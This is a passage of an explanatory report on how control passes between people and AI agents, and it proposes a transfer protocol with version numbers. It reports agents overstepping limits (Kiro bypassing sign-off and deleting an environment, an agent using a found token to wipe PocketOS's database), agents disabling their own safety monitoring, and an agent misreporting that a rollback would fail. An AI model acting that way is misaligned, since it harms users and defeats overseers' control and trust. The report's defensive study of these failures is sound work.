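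If asking the user takes one minute and deleting an unwanted draft also takes one minute, the agent needs to be only 50% sure that the user wants the draft before creating it without asking. If an unwanted purchase takes half an hour to sort out, the agent needs to be 97% sure. (These times are invented.) The Claude chatbot that created an email draft on inferred permission was therefore taking a much smaller risk than Operator was when it bought eggs. Creating the draft was still a breach, though a harmless one, because an explicit setting required approval, whereas Operator's purchase was a bad guess.

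It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent guessed wrong about what it was allowed to do or did something worse. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or evading oversight.

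### One agent passes authority to another

An agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, often called a sub-agent. In the system that Bui describes, each sub-agent starts with an empty message history but receives the components that manage the current mode and approvals. The sub-agent can therefore receive authority without seeing the conversation that limited that authority.

Suppose a developer tells her agent not to touch the payment code, and later asks it to fix some failing tests. The agent delegates the task to a sub-agent. Unless the agent repeats the restriction, the sub-agent has no reason to avoid the payment code. The effect is the same as when compaction drops a rule, except that the sub-agent never had the rule. Bui's design reduces the risk by giving each sub-agent a limited list of tools, but a tool that can edit the tests can probably edit the payment code too. The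 design implies this risk, but Bui reports no case of it.

In the closest documented case, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in December 2025. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

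Their account does not suggest that anyone had told Kiro to leave the environment in place, so the case fits ambiguity better than disobedience. The engineers' process required two people, but Kiro's permissions did not include that requirement. Such a gap would be even harder to spot with a sub-agent, because a developer who checked her conversation with the main agent would still find her restriction there, and it would appear to be in force.

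## Why people take over from AI agents too late

A person who notices that an agent has overstepped may still be unable to stop it in time. Agents act quickly, and the person supervising them may be using another program or be in another building. Drivers need about three seconds on average to take over when a car asks them to. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI agents, because researchers have mostly measured whether people catch an agent's errors, not how long they take to regain control.

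### Five parts of the delay

After an agent makes a mistake, a person has to do five things, and each takes time.

1. Notice the problem. This can be hard even for someone who is watching. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between a panel with the agent's plan and another with its live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.
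2. Reach the controls. Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop her agent from deleting email.
3. Understand what the agent has done. This probably takes longest for someone who has been away while it worked.
4. Stop it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that in widely used open-source software for building agents, pausing or cancelling a run often did not hold back actions already under way. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a bot at an Australian telecommunications company that kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.
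5. Deal with the actions already sent. Stopping the bot did not bring back the technicians on the road. In another of their cases, an agent that was exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

If the damage becomes final $d$ seconds after the first visible sign of trouble, the person is in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{reach}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{stop}}<d$$

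The fifth step is needed only when the person is too late. The other steps can happen in a different order. When a pause does no harm, the person should stop the agent first and then work out what happened, which removes the third term from the sum.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

For some actions, $d$ is so small that no supervisor could react in time. One example is the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database and backups, which Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found the access token on a developer's machine. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent needed only a single command to Railway,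 which hosted the live database.

Someone watching the agent would have had nine seconds at most to read the command, realise that a string of letters and digits stood for the live database, and press stop. In tests for *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 averaged 3.75 seconds per step, a pace that allows two or three steps in nine seconds. The watcher may have had even less time, because once the agent had sent the command, stopping the agent would not have stopped Railway from carrying it out.

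A request for approval would have come before the command, when a refusal could still have prevented the damage. But the request might have shown only the command, with the same string of letters and digits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains.

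PocketOS got its data back. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite. A person who deleted the same database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. On 1 May 2026, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* that the 48 hours now apply to both.

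That change makes $d$ about 19,000 times longer than nine seconds. The supervisor is no faster, but two days is enough time to notice that the database is missing and restore it. However, undoing works only for actions that leave something to restore. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also describe a finance company's agent that someone tricked into exporting 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left. A longer waiting period for deletions would not have helped.

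### What approval catches

Before Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

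Anthropic reports that the testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier had let through. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% could be explained by approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests the more of them they approve. Or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest all along. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

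The 13.6% figure may also be too low for ordinary work, because the testers had no codebase of their own to lose and Anthropic was testing a product that it wanted to promote. On the other hand, the planted commands were more clearly dangerous than many real ones. Anthropic's classifier did less well on real cases. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic writes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

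Requiring a person's approval can still leave the decision with the agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous (an invented proportion). A person who approves all the safe requests and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop one or two. The other eight or nine will run with the person's approval on record. A request has a 1% chance of being dangerous before the person reviews it, and still about a 0.9% chance after they approve it. The person can formally refuse any of the 1,000 actions, but almost all of them turn out as they would have if the agent had decided alone.

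Many people go further and turn off some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. These users can at least know that they aren't reviewing the agent's actions, while someone who clicks through every prompt may believe that they are.

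Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this decline likely. Users have to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users also lose the practice they need to judge the agent's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983, when she wrote that operators lost the skills they would need if the machine failed. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could carry over into training, since developers commonly train models on human feedback.

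Their position paper contains no new experiment, and much of the evidence for fading skills comes from other uses of AI. Their claim that people lose track of what an agent is doing has more direct support.

### Errors that look like success

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent. Each person completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check in the other two but contained a hidden mistake, such as ignoring refunds in a billing program. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

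Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden mistakes with usable results. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required check, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its own code, but this produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in only 35 cases. In five of those 35, they misread the evidence. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts that missed the mistake and had a confidence rating.

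A visible failure may briefly help people catch hidden mistakes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Participants in the study took 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. These are not takeover times, because fixing a mistake itself takes time. The agent had also already finished its work, so nothing was getting worse while the participants read.

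Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found across three user studies that people missed errors when they read long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

Measuring the delay directly would require a live agent that makes a mistake at a known moment, a person who is free to stop it, and a clock that runs until the agent's last action has ended. It would also require agreement on when the person should step in, which is hard to reach. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rules to mark when an agent needed interrupting, and they barely agreed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) takes a partial step towards such a measurement by marking when errors began, and whether the agent recovered by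 itself, in 986 recordings of agents using browsers and desktop programs. However, it has no live supervisors to time.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

The low catch rates come from people who approve actions one at a time or check finished work. An experienced user might instead let the agent run and step in only when something looks wrong. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, and there is some evidence that people do it.

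In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. A turn is the work the agent does before control returns to the user.

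*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people stepped in when an agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, or ignored a limit such as "under $100". These errors tend to be visible and develop over several steps, so a person who glances at the screen now and then has a fair chance of catching them before they matter.

Still, the usage data can't show that experienced users supervise well. Interruptions are counted the same way whether they prevented a disaster or the user just thought of something to add. People who found the agent hard to control may have stopped using it before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, includes the caveat that manual approval was the default at the time. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from users who always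 wanted the agent to act more independently but took time to change the setting.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill in Python predicted who would fix the hidden mistakes, but experience with agents did not. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. If this holds more widely, a good supervisor needs to know the work, and frequent use of agents doesn't make up for not knowing it.

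People also need enough time to interrupt selectively. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted 45 seconds. Someone who checks on the agent every half minute could catch a loop, but would probably have missed the whole PocketOS deletion.

### When an agent should ask, wait or pause

An agent that recognises a risky decision can hand it to a person, but it then has to decide how long to wait for an answer. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), using software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a group of researchers. If a user didn't say whether he would attend, his assistant could keep waiting while his colleagues sat in the meeting room, or it could decide for him and perhaps get it wrong.

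Their answer is a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of moves. The assistant might ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, ask someone else, and finally decide by itself. The expected utility of a strategy is

$$EU=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,\bigl[Q(t)-W(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Here $p(t)$ describes how likely it is that the decision comes at time $t$, $Q(t)$ is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and $W(t)$ is the cost of having waited until then. For a strategy of asking one person, waiting until time $T$ and then letting the agent decide, this becomes

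$$EU(T)=\int_0^T p(t)\,\bigl[Q_h-W(t)\bigr]\,dt+P(\text{no answer by }T)\,\bigl[Q_a-W(T)\bigr]$$

where $Q_h$ is the quality of the person's decision and $Q_a$ that of the agent's. A delaying action, such as postponing the meeting, has a fixed cost $c$ and buys an amount of time $D$. If the agent takes it at the start, waiting costs only $c$ until time $D$, and $c+W(t-D)$ after that.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new database. The shop is closed during the move and loses £3 a minute. The agent finds two conflicting lists of orders and has to keep one. Keeping the right list is worth £100, and keeping the wrong one is worth nothing. The owner always chooses correctly, her colleague does so 85% of the time, and the agent 60%. The owner takes 20 minutes to answer on average, and the colleague takes five. Both response times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance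 of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the agent has waited. All these numbers are invented.

For the owner, that chance is about 5%. Her answer would improve the decision by £40, so waiting another minute gains about £2 on average and costs £3. Without a way to pause, the agent shouldn't wait for her at all. The colleague is less reliable but quicker, so he is worth waiting for.

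Now suppose that the agent can reopen the shop on the old database for 30 minutes, at a cost of £5 in repeated work. The old server shuts down after that, and the losses resume. The chance that the owner answers within the 30 minutes is

$$P(T_h\le 30)=1-e^{-30/20}\approx 0.78$$

where $T_h$ is her response time. If she doesn't answer, the agent decides. The expected value is therefore $0.78\times 100+0.22\times 60-5$, or about £86.

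| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | £60 |
| Ask the owner and wait as long as it takes | £40 |
| Ask the owner, wait 10 minutes, then decide | £52 |
| Ask the colleague and wait as long as it takes | £70 |
| Pause, ask the colleague, decide after 30 minutes | £80 |
| Pause, ask the owner, decide after 30 minutes | £86 |

The pause changes the best choice from asking the colleague to asking the owner, and it would do so at any price below about £21. More generally, pausing to ask someone is better than having the agent decide at once if

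$$P(T_h\le D)\,(Q_h-Q_a)>c$$

By the same inequality, even a pause that does little harm is not worthwhile if the person asked is unlikely to answer in time. If the owner is asleep and takes eight hours to answer on average, she has only a 6% chance of replying within the 30 minutes. Pausing for her is worth about £57, less than letting the agent decide at once. The agent should instead pause and ask the colleague.

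The assumption that the owner always chooses correctly is optimistic. If she has already answered 50 requests that day, her answer may be no better than the agent's own choice. Then $Q_h-Q_a$ is zero, and no pause is worthwhile, however quickly she replies. Each request also makes later ones less useful, because it uses up some of the attention that makes her answers valuable.

Pauses can also add up. One of the meeting assistants postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each delay followed from a learned rule that did not account for the people waiting.

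At PocketOS, it would have been easy to work out that the agent should ask before deleting anything. It was working on a test system, so waiting for an answer would have done little harm, while a wrong deletion could stop the whole business. But the agent apparently didn't treat the deletion as a decision to hand over. Abdelwahab writes that it considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. A formula for when to ask can't help if the agent doesn't recognise that there is a decision to ask about.

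Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend such decision rules for today's agents. The models would have to allow for irreversible actions, tools with uncertain results and people who may be unavailable. They add that handing a problem to a person achieves little if that person lacks the time, expertise or context to solve it.

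### What a person needs to know when taking over

Time and expertise are hard for an agent to supply, but it can provide context. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes that an agent that gives up should hand over the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for stopping. A person also needs to know what is still running or scheduled and what can be undone. For the online shop, a briefing might look like this:

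| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Why has the agent stopped? | It found two conflicting lists of orders. |
| What is the current state? | The shop is open on the old database until 18:00. Customer records are copied, orders are not. |
| What is unfinished? | An email about the move goes to all customers at 17:45 unless someone cancels it. |
| What can be undone? | The copied records can be deleted. Twelve refunds have gone out and can't be recalled. |
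| What did the agent decide without asking? | It kept the newer address for 40 customers who had two. |

The email is the most urgent item because it will go out while the owner is still thinking about the orders. If she takes over without knowing about it, the email will still go out even though she has stopped the agent.

An agent makes many choices that the user never sees. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can search the record of a long task and find both these choices and the evidence a user would need to check them.

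Leaving out one fact about a pending action can mislead someone. In the Railway forum post *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon described deleting a storage volume, seeing it still listed, and repeating the command several times. The deletion had worked, but the success message left out that the volume was in a 48-hour waiting period.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a briefing helps people take over from an agent faster or better. Xu's prototype completed 84% of its runs with a monitoring layer and 76% without. But the monitored version handed over only three times in 517 runs, and only one of those handovers ended in success, so they can't explain the improvement. The experiment also didn't time any people.

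An agent's briefing about itself can also be wrong. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. At PocketOS, even the hosting company's own display misleadingly made the backups look unavailable. It is best to check the system that holds the data to see whether something can be undone, and a person who reads "can't be undone" should ask the hosting company before giving up.

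## Designing transfers that cannot happen silently

A good briefing helps the owner of the online shop take over from her agent, but the software still has to determine when control passes to her. Otherwise she and the agent may both write to the database, or each may wait for the other. The protocol proposed below combines ideas from cockpits, railways and distributed computing. No current product seems to include all of it, and the evidence for some parts is much better than for others.

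### Four states

The protocol treats each thing that an agent can change, such as a database or a mail account, as a separate resource. At any time, the agent controls the resource, the person controls it, one of them has offered control of it to the other, or it is in a safe fallback state. While an offer is open, whoever made it keeps control, as in the pilots' three-step exchange. In the fallback state, neither can change the resource, and the system runs only a fixed routine that a person approved in advance, such as reopening the shop on its old database.

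| Change | Who can start it | What each side sees | What counts as acceptance | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent offers control | Agent | Person: briefing and deadline. Agent: "offer open" | Person presses "take control" for that resource | Fallback |
| Person takes control unasked | Person | Person: "requested", then "you have control". Agent: notice that it has lost control | The resource confirms; the agent has no say | Screen shows "unconfirmed" and the software tries to stop the agent |
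| Person hands control to the agent | Person | Both: the task, its limits and its end time | Software reads the limits back and the person confirms them | Person keeps control |
| Stop | Person, agent or monitoring software | Both: "stopping", then "stopped" | None; the resource confirms | Screen shows "stop unconfirmed" |
| Person's time runs out | Software, after a warning | Person: countdown. Agent: "nobody in control" | None | Fallback |
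| Leaving the fallback state | Person | Both: current state of the resource | As for taking control or handing it over | Fallback continues |

When a person hands control to an agent, the system should read the agent's limits back to her from stored settings rather than have the model restate them, because a model can repeat a rule perfectly and no longer retain it an hour later.

The table makes it easier to take authority from the agent than to give it more. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) has a similar asymmetry in its mathematical model, where a person can take control alone but can hand it back only by mutual agreement.

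### Six rules

1. Each resource has at most one holder. The person and the agent can divide a task between them, but they can't both write to the same database.
2. Nobody gains authority without confirming it, while a loss of authority takes effect at once. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes this for personal agents, in a design paper that reports no implementation.
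3. Silence never counts as acceptance. If no reply comes, the resource stays as it is or goes to the fallback state.
4. Restrictions live outside the agent's conversation, where the agent can't edit them.
5. Every approval names an action, a scope and an expiry time.
6. The resource rejects commands from a former holder, even if that holder sent them while still in control.

The fourth rule responds to the lost restrictions described earlier. Restrictions can also be lost without compaction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how they weaken in the notes one agent writes for another, when the second agent sees the note but not the full policy. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) built a system that stores permissions separately and checks each attempted action against them. A user could let an agent read her calendar for October and nothing else. If she then asked it to find room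 for a meeting, it couldn't make room by deleting an event. Such a system doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one, and it enforces only the restrictions someone has written into it.

For the fifth rule, *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) ties each approval to one target, so the same command on a different target needs a new approval. Its design can also check for a withdrawn approval immediately before the action takes effect.

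Together, the rules give the resource a test to apply to every command $c$:

$$\text{accept } c \iff v_c=v_r,\quad c\in S,\quad c\notin B,\quad t<T$$

Here $S$ is the set of approved actions, $B$ the set of banned ones, $t$ the time the command arrives and $T$ the time the approval expires. The command's version number $v_c$ must match the resource's current version number $v_r$. All four conditions matter. For example, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an approval can lapse while the version number stays the same.

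### Leases and version numbers

The version number comes from distributed computing, where many programs on many machines share the same data. A program that wants to change a file first obtains a lease, which is a right to use the file that ends after a set time unless the program renews it. The time limit prevents a crashed program from holding the file forever. But a lease alone doesn't guarantee a single writer, as Kleppmann (2016) shows with this sequence:

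1. Program A obtains the lease and the number 33.
2. A freezes, perhaps because it is clearing its memory. Its lease runs out in the meantime.
3. Program B obtains the lease and the number 34, and writes to the file.
4. A wakes up, unaware that any time has passed, and sends its own change with the number 33.
5. The storage system has already processed a command numbered 34, so it rejects 33.

Engineers call the number a fencing token. Program A can't solve the problem by checking the clock before it writes, because it could freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay a command. Kleppmann mentions a GitHub incident in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

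Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the idea to agents and stresses that the check must happen at the resource. A scheduler that checks before sending out work relies on its own record of which agents are still active, and the failure occurs because that record is wrong.

A takeover by a person needs one change to Kleppmann's scheme. His storage system receives number 34 only when program B first writes. The shop owner might read for ten minutes before changing anything, and the storage system would still accept 33 during that time. The takeover therefore has to raise the number at the resource itself, and her screen shouldn't show "you have control" until the resource confirms the new number.

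Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested what happens without this step. In two runs they only cancelled the task, and in a third they withdrew the agent's authority in a central register without updating the resource. In all three, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through. When the resource also enforced the change, it rejected the late action, even after a restart. The few scripted runs demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often late actions occur.

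### A database migration with a lost reply

*The times and version numbers in this illustrative example are invented.* An agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database to a new one, and the shop is closed during the move. One gateway checks every command to either database, so the two count as a single resource.

| Time | Event | In control | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00:00 | The owner gives the agent the databases until 18:00 and bans it from deleting the old orders. | Agent | 7 |
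| 17:19:40 | The agent sends a command, numbered 7, to replace the order list. It gets stuck in a queue. | Agent | 7 |
| 17:20:00 | The agent finds a second, conflicting order list. It offers the owner control and gives her ten minutes to answer. | Agent, offer open | 7 |
| 17:24:00 | The owner presses "take control" on her phone in a lift. There is no signal, and the phone shows "sending". | Agent, offer open | 7 |
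| 17:30:00 | No answer has arrived. The gateway moves to the fallback state, and a fixed routine reopens the shop on the old database. | Nobody | 8 |
| 17:31:10 | The phone reconnects and delivers her answer, numbered 7. The gateway rejects it, and the phone shows "offer expired, nobody in control". | Nobody | 8 |
| 17:34:00 | At her laptop, the owner reads the briefing and presses "take control". The gateway confirms. | Owner | 9 |
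| 17:36:25 | The agent's command from 17:19 arrives, numbered 7. The gateway rejects it. | Owner | 9 |
| 17:50:00 | The owner has chosen the right list. She offers control to the agent until 18:30, and confirms the limits when the software reads them back. | Agent | 10 |

The danger at 17:24 is that the owner will think she has control while the agent still has it. If the phone had shown "you have control" as soon as she pressed the button, it would have led her to believe this.

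Rejecting her answer is reasonable, though it may seem harsh given that she did send it. She agreed to take over a closed shop with an unresolved question about its orders, and by 17:31 the shop was open and taking new orders. Confirming again takes her a few minutes and makes it more likely that she reads the current state first.

The agent was entitled to send its command at 17:19. Without the version number, the command would have replaced the order list while the owner was comparing the two versions, and she would have had no reason to suspect the agent.

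If the command had got through the queue at 17:19, though, raising the number later would not have restored the old list. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that a new version number is not evidence that an earlier action didn't happen. The briefing should therefore include commands whose outcome is unknown.

Version numbers also don't prevent an agent from doing the same thing twice. Khan found that LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, restarts a step from the beginning after a person approves something in it. Any action that ran before the approval request then runs again. A second refund would have the current version number and pass the check, so each action also needs its own identifier to let the payment service recognise a repeat.

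### Stopping the agent and taking control

"Stop" and "I take control" should be separate commands because they commit the person to different things. Someone on a train who presses "stop" is only asking the agent to stop working. If the button also made her the holder of control, the system would treat her as running the migration, which she can't do from there, and would not start the fallback routine. She might also want to take control of the databases while the agent continues resizing product photos.

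*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) presents a draft standard for people and agents who share work. The standard separates pause, resume and cancel from handoffs, in which one participant proposes the transfer and work moves only after the other accepts.

Stopping an agent has to stop more than the action on the screen. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), about the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, specifies that after a stop, no tool should start, the software should send no new request to the model, helper agents should stop, and open approval requests should disappear. If an old request stayed open, a person might click "approve" and restart the work she had just stopped.

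Tests covered all of those conditions, although one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and nobody found out why. The software still did not report stops to the model accurately. When a stop closed an approval request, the software told the model that the request was "denied, do not retry". This would make it seem that a user who only wanted a moment to look had refused the action for good.

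One key press without a confirmation is enough to stop most software tasks, because they can usually pause safely. A moving car can't pause safely, so the automation has to carry out a manoeuvre to stop it.

### When pausing does harm

Some software tasks resemble the car for part of their duration. What "stop" should do in the migration depends on how far the agent has got:

| Stage | What "stop" does |
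|---|---|
| Copying customer records while the shop is open | Pauses at once |
| Copying orders while the shop is closed | Discards the partial copy and reopens the shop on the old database |
| Switching the shop to the new database | Finishes the switch, which takes seconds, then pauses |
| After the old database has gone | Keeps the shop open on the new one and blocks further changes |

The agent should have to name the fallback for each stage before starting it, so that a person can object while there is still a choice. A fixed routine should then carry out the fallback, because a stop that depends on the model's cooperation may fail when it is most needed. Jarmak similarly advises keeping recovery in general out of reach of whatever might fail. If stopping takes time, the screen should show "stopping, shop reopens in about 40 seconds" so that the owner doesn't press the button again or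 assume it is broken.

A stage with no safe fallback is the hardest case. The best remedy is to redesign the stage so that it has one, for example by keeping the old database for another week. If that's impossible, a person should confirm that they are present before the stage begins. This is a weak substitute because they may be gone ten minutes later.

### What current standards and toolkits provide

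Two standards cover much of the communication around agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes nine task states, including "input required" (the task waits for an answer) and four final states, such as "completed" and "canceled". None of the nine records who has control. The methods that the Agentic AI Foundation lists for A2A let a program send messages and look up, follow and cancel tasks, but not transfer control of a resource.

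Cancelling a task also may not stop it. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A attempts a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* states that if an agent supports cancellation, one should expect no more updates about the task after cancelling it. It is easy to mistake this silence for inactivity. Zhu and Wang likewise read MCP's cancellation as a request that doesn't prove the underlying work has ended. They consider this reasonable for remote work, some of which may already be irreversible.

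The CHAP draft comes closest to the protocol proposed here, but it has two gaps. It doesn't secure the outside tools that agents use, so it wouldn't by itself block a late command to a database. It also lets an agent ask a short question with a default answer that applies if the person doesn't reply in time. This is harmless when the default is the cautious option, but if the default is "go ahead", silence would count as acceptance. *XFlow* (2026) makes responsibility explicit by naming the receiver and a condition for each handoff. The receiver gets the work once the condition is true, so the receiver's acceptance is required only if whoever writes the workflow remembers to include it as a condition.

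Toolkits for building agents often have an interrupt function, which pauses a run until a person approves an action. Khan tested six of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five could pause for approval before an action, and in all five, another action in the same step ran while the first waited. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, before anyone could have refused. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran during the pause.

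When Khan had real models plan the work, the problem occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. Those tasks were designed to make the problem possible. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models took one action at a time, so the everyday risk is probably lower. But that risk depends on how the model tends to act, not on the approval function.

The sixth toolkit, CrewAI, requests human review only after the action. *Airlock* lists no way to stop or cancel a run in CrewAI version 1.15.28, only limits on time and number of steps.

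### Which rules have evidence behind them

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system that lets only one coding agent at a time write to a working copy of the code and uses rising version numbers to block earlier writers. On six pairs of programming tasks, agents working in parallel without coordination got two pairs right. Agents using the strict form of Claim Plane got all six right, but they had to take turns every time. Agents that took turns without Claim Plane got four right. Because the agents took turns in both cases, the difference between four and six may be chance.

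| Rule | Evidence with agents | Support from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| One holder for each resource | Nikolaev's six pairs | Ship collisions after unnoticed transfers |
| No gain of authority without confirmation | None; design proposals only | Three-step exchange, itself without accident statistics |
| Silence is not acceptance | None | Aviation; some railway modes |
| Restrictions outside the conversation | Good evidence that conversations lose them; case studies of enforcement by Sharma and Grossman | Ordinary computer access control |
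| Approvals with action, scope and expiry | Incidents in which broad approvals did damage; prototypes | Ordinary computer access control |
| Late commands rejected | Software tests by Khan and by Zhu and Wang | Long use in distributed computing |

The rules about software therefore have the best support. The evidence for the rules about people comes mostly from pilots and train drivers, who are trained and do little else while on duty. A shop owner using a phone in a lift has no such training and has other work to do.

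### Objections

More rules could mean more prompts, and people already approve requests without reading them. The protocol requires confirmation only when an agent gains authority, so an agent that stays within its limits triggers no prompts. Expiry times are a bigger worry, because permissions may need frequent renewal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) limits read permissions to 60 minutes and write permissions to 20. If the owner had to confirm each renewal, an agent that wrote to one database for eight hours would interrupt her 24 times. It would be better for software to renew these permissions automatically, within a scope and end time that she approved once.

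Exclusive control can also cause deadlock. If the owner takes control of the database and falls asleep, the agent can't continue. When her time in control runs out, the database goes to the fallback state, and a colleague can then take control. Control should not return to the agent automatically, because that would treat her silence as consent. Two agents can also block each other if one controls the database, the other controls the mail account, and each needs both, in which case one has to give up control of what it holds.

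*LeaseGuard* (2026) allows software to reclaim a resource from a holder that has stopped working properly, but requires explicit authority to take it from a healthy one. Software can misjudge whether a holder is healthy, since a slow agent looks much like one that has stopped. Version numbers limit the damage, because the resource rejects any commands the slow agent sends with an outdated number.

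The checks add very little delay. Khan's external gate, which every action had to pass, added about a millisecond per write. Waiting for a person takes far longer. In the earlier calculation for the shop, the best strategy was to pause, ask the owner, and let the agent decide if she hadn't answered after 30 minutes. The third rule allows this only if the owner agreed beforehand, for example by choosing "if I don't answer in 30 minutes, pick a list yourself". Her approval then comes from that choice, which has a scope and an expiry, rather than from her silence.

 

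The protocol could also give false assurance, because a gate controls only the commands that pass through it. If the agent has its own database password, or finds an access token as the PocketOS agent did, it can bypass the gate while the owner's screen shows that she is in control. Zhu and Wang's design therefore has three results: the old authority is gone, it is still live, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. A timeout never counts as success. The owner's screen also needs an "unknown" label, which is more useful to her than a reassuring guess.

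The protocol also can't confirm that the new holder is ready. Pressing "take control" proves little more than a driver's "I'm ready" does, and a person with the current version number can still choose the wrong list. Shahid and colleagues list mechanical approval as an open problem for their draft.

### Measuring whether people know who is in control

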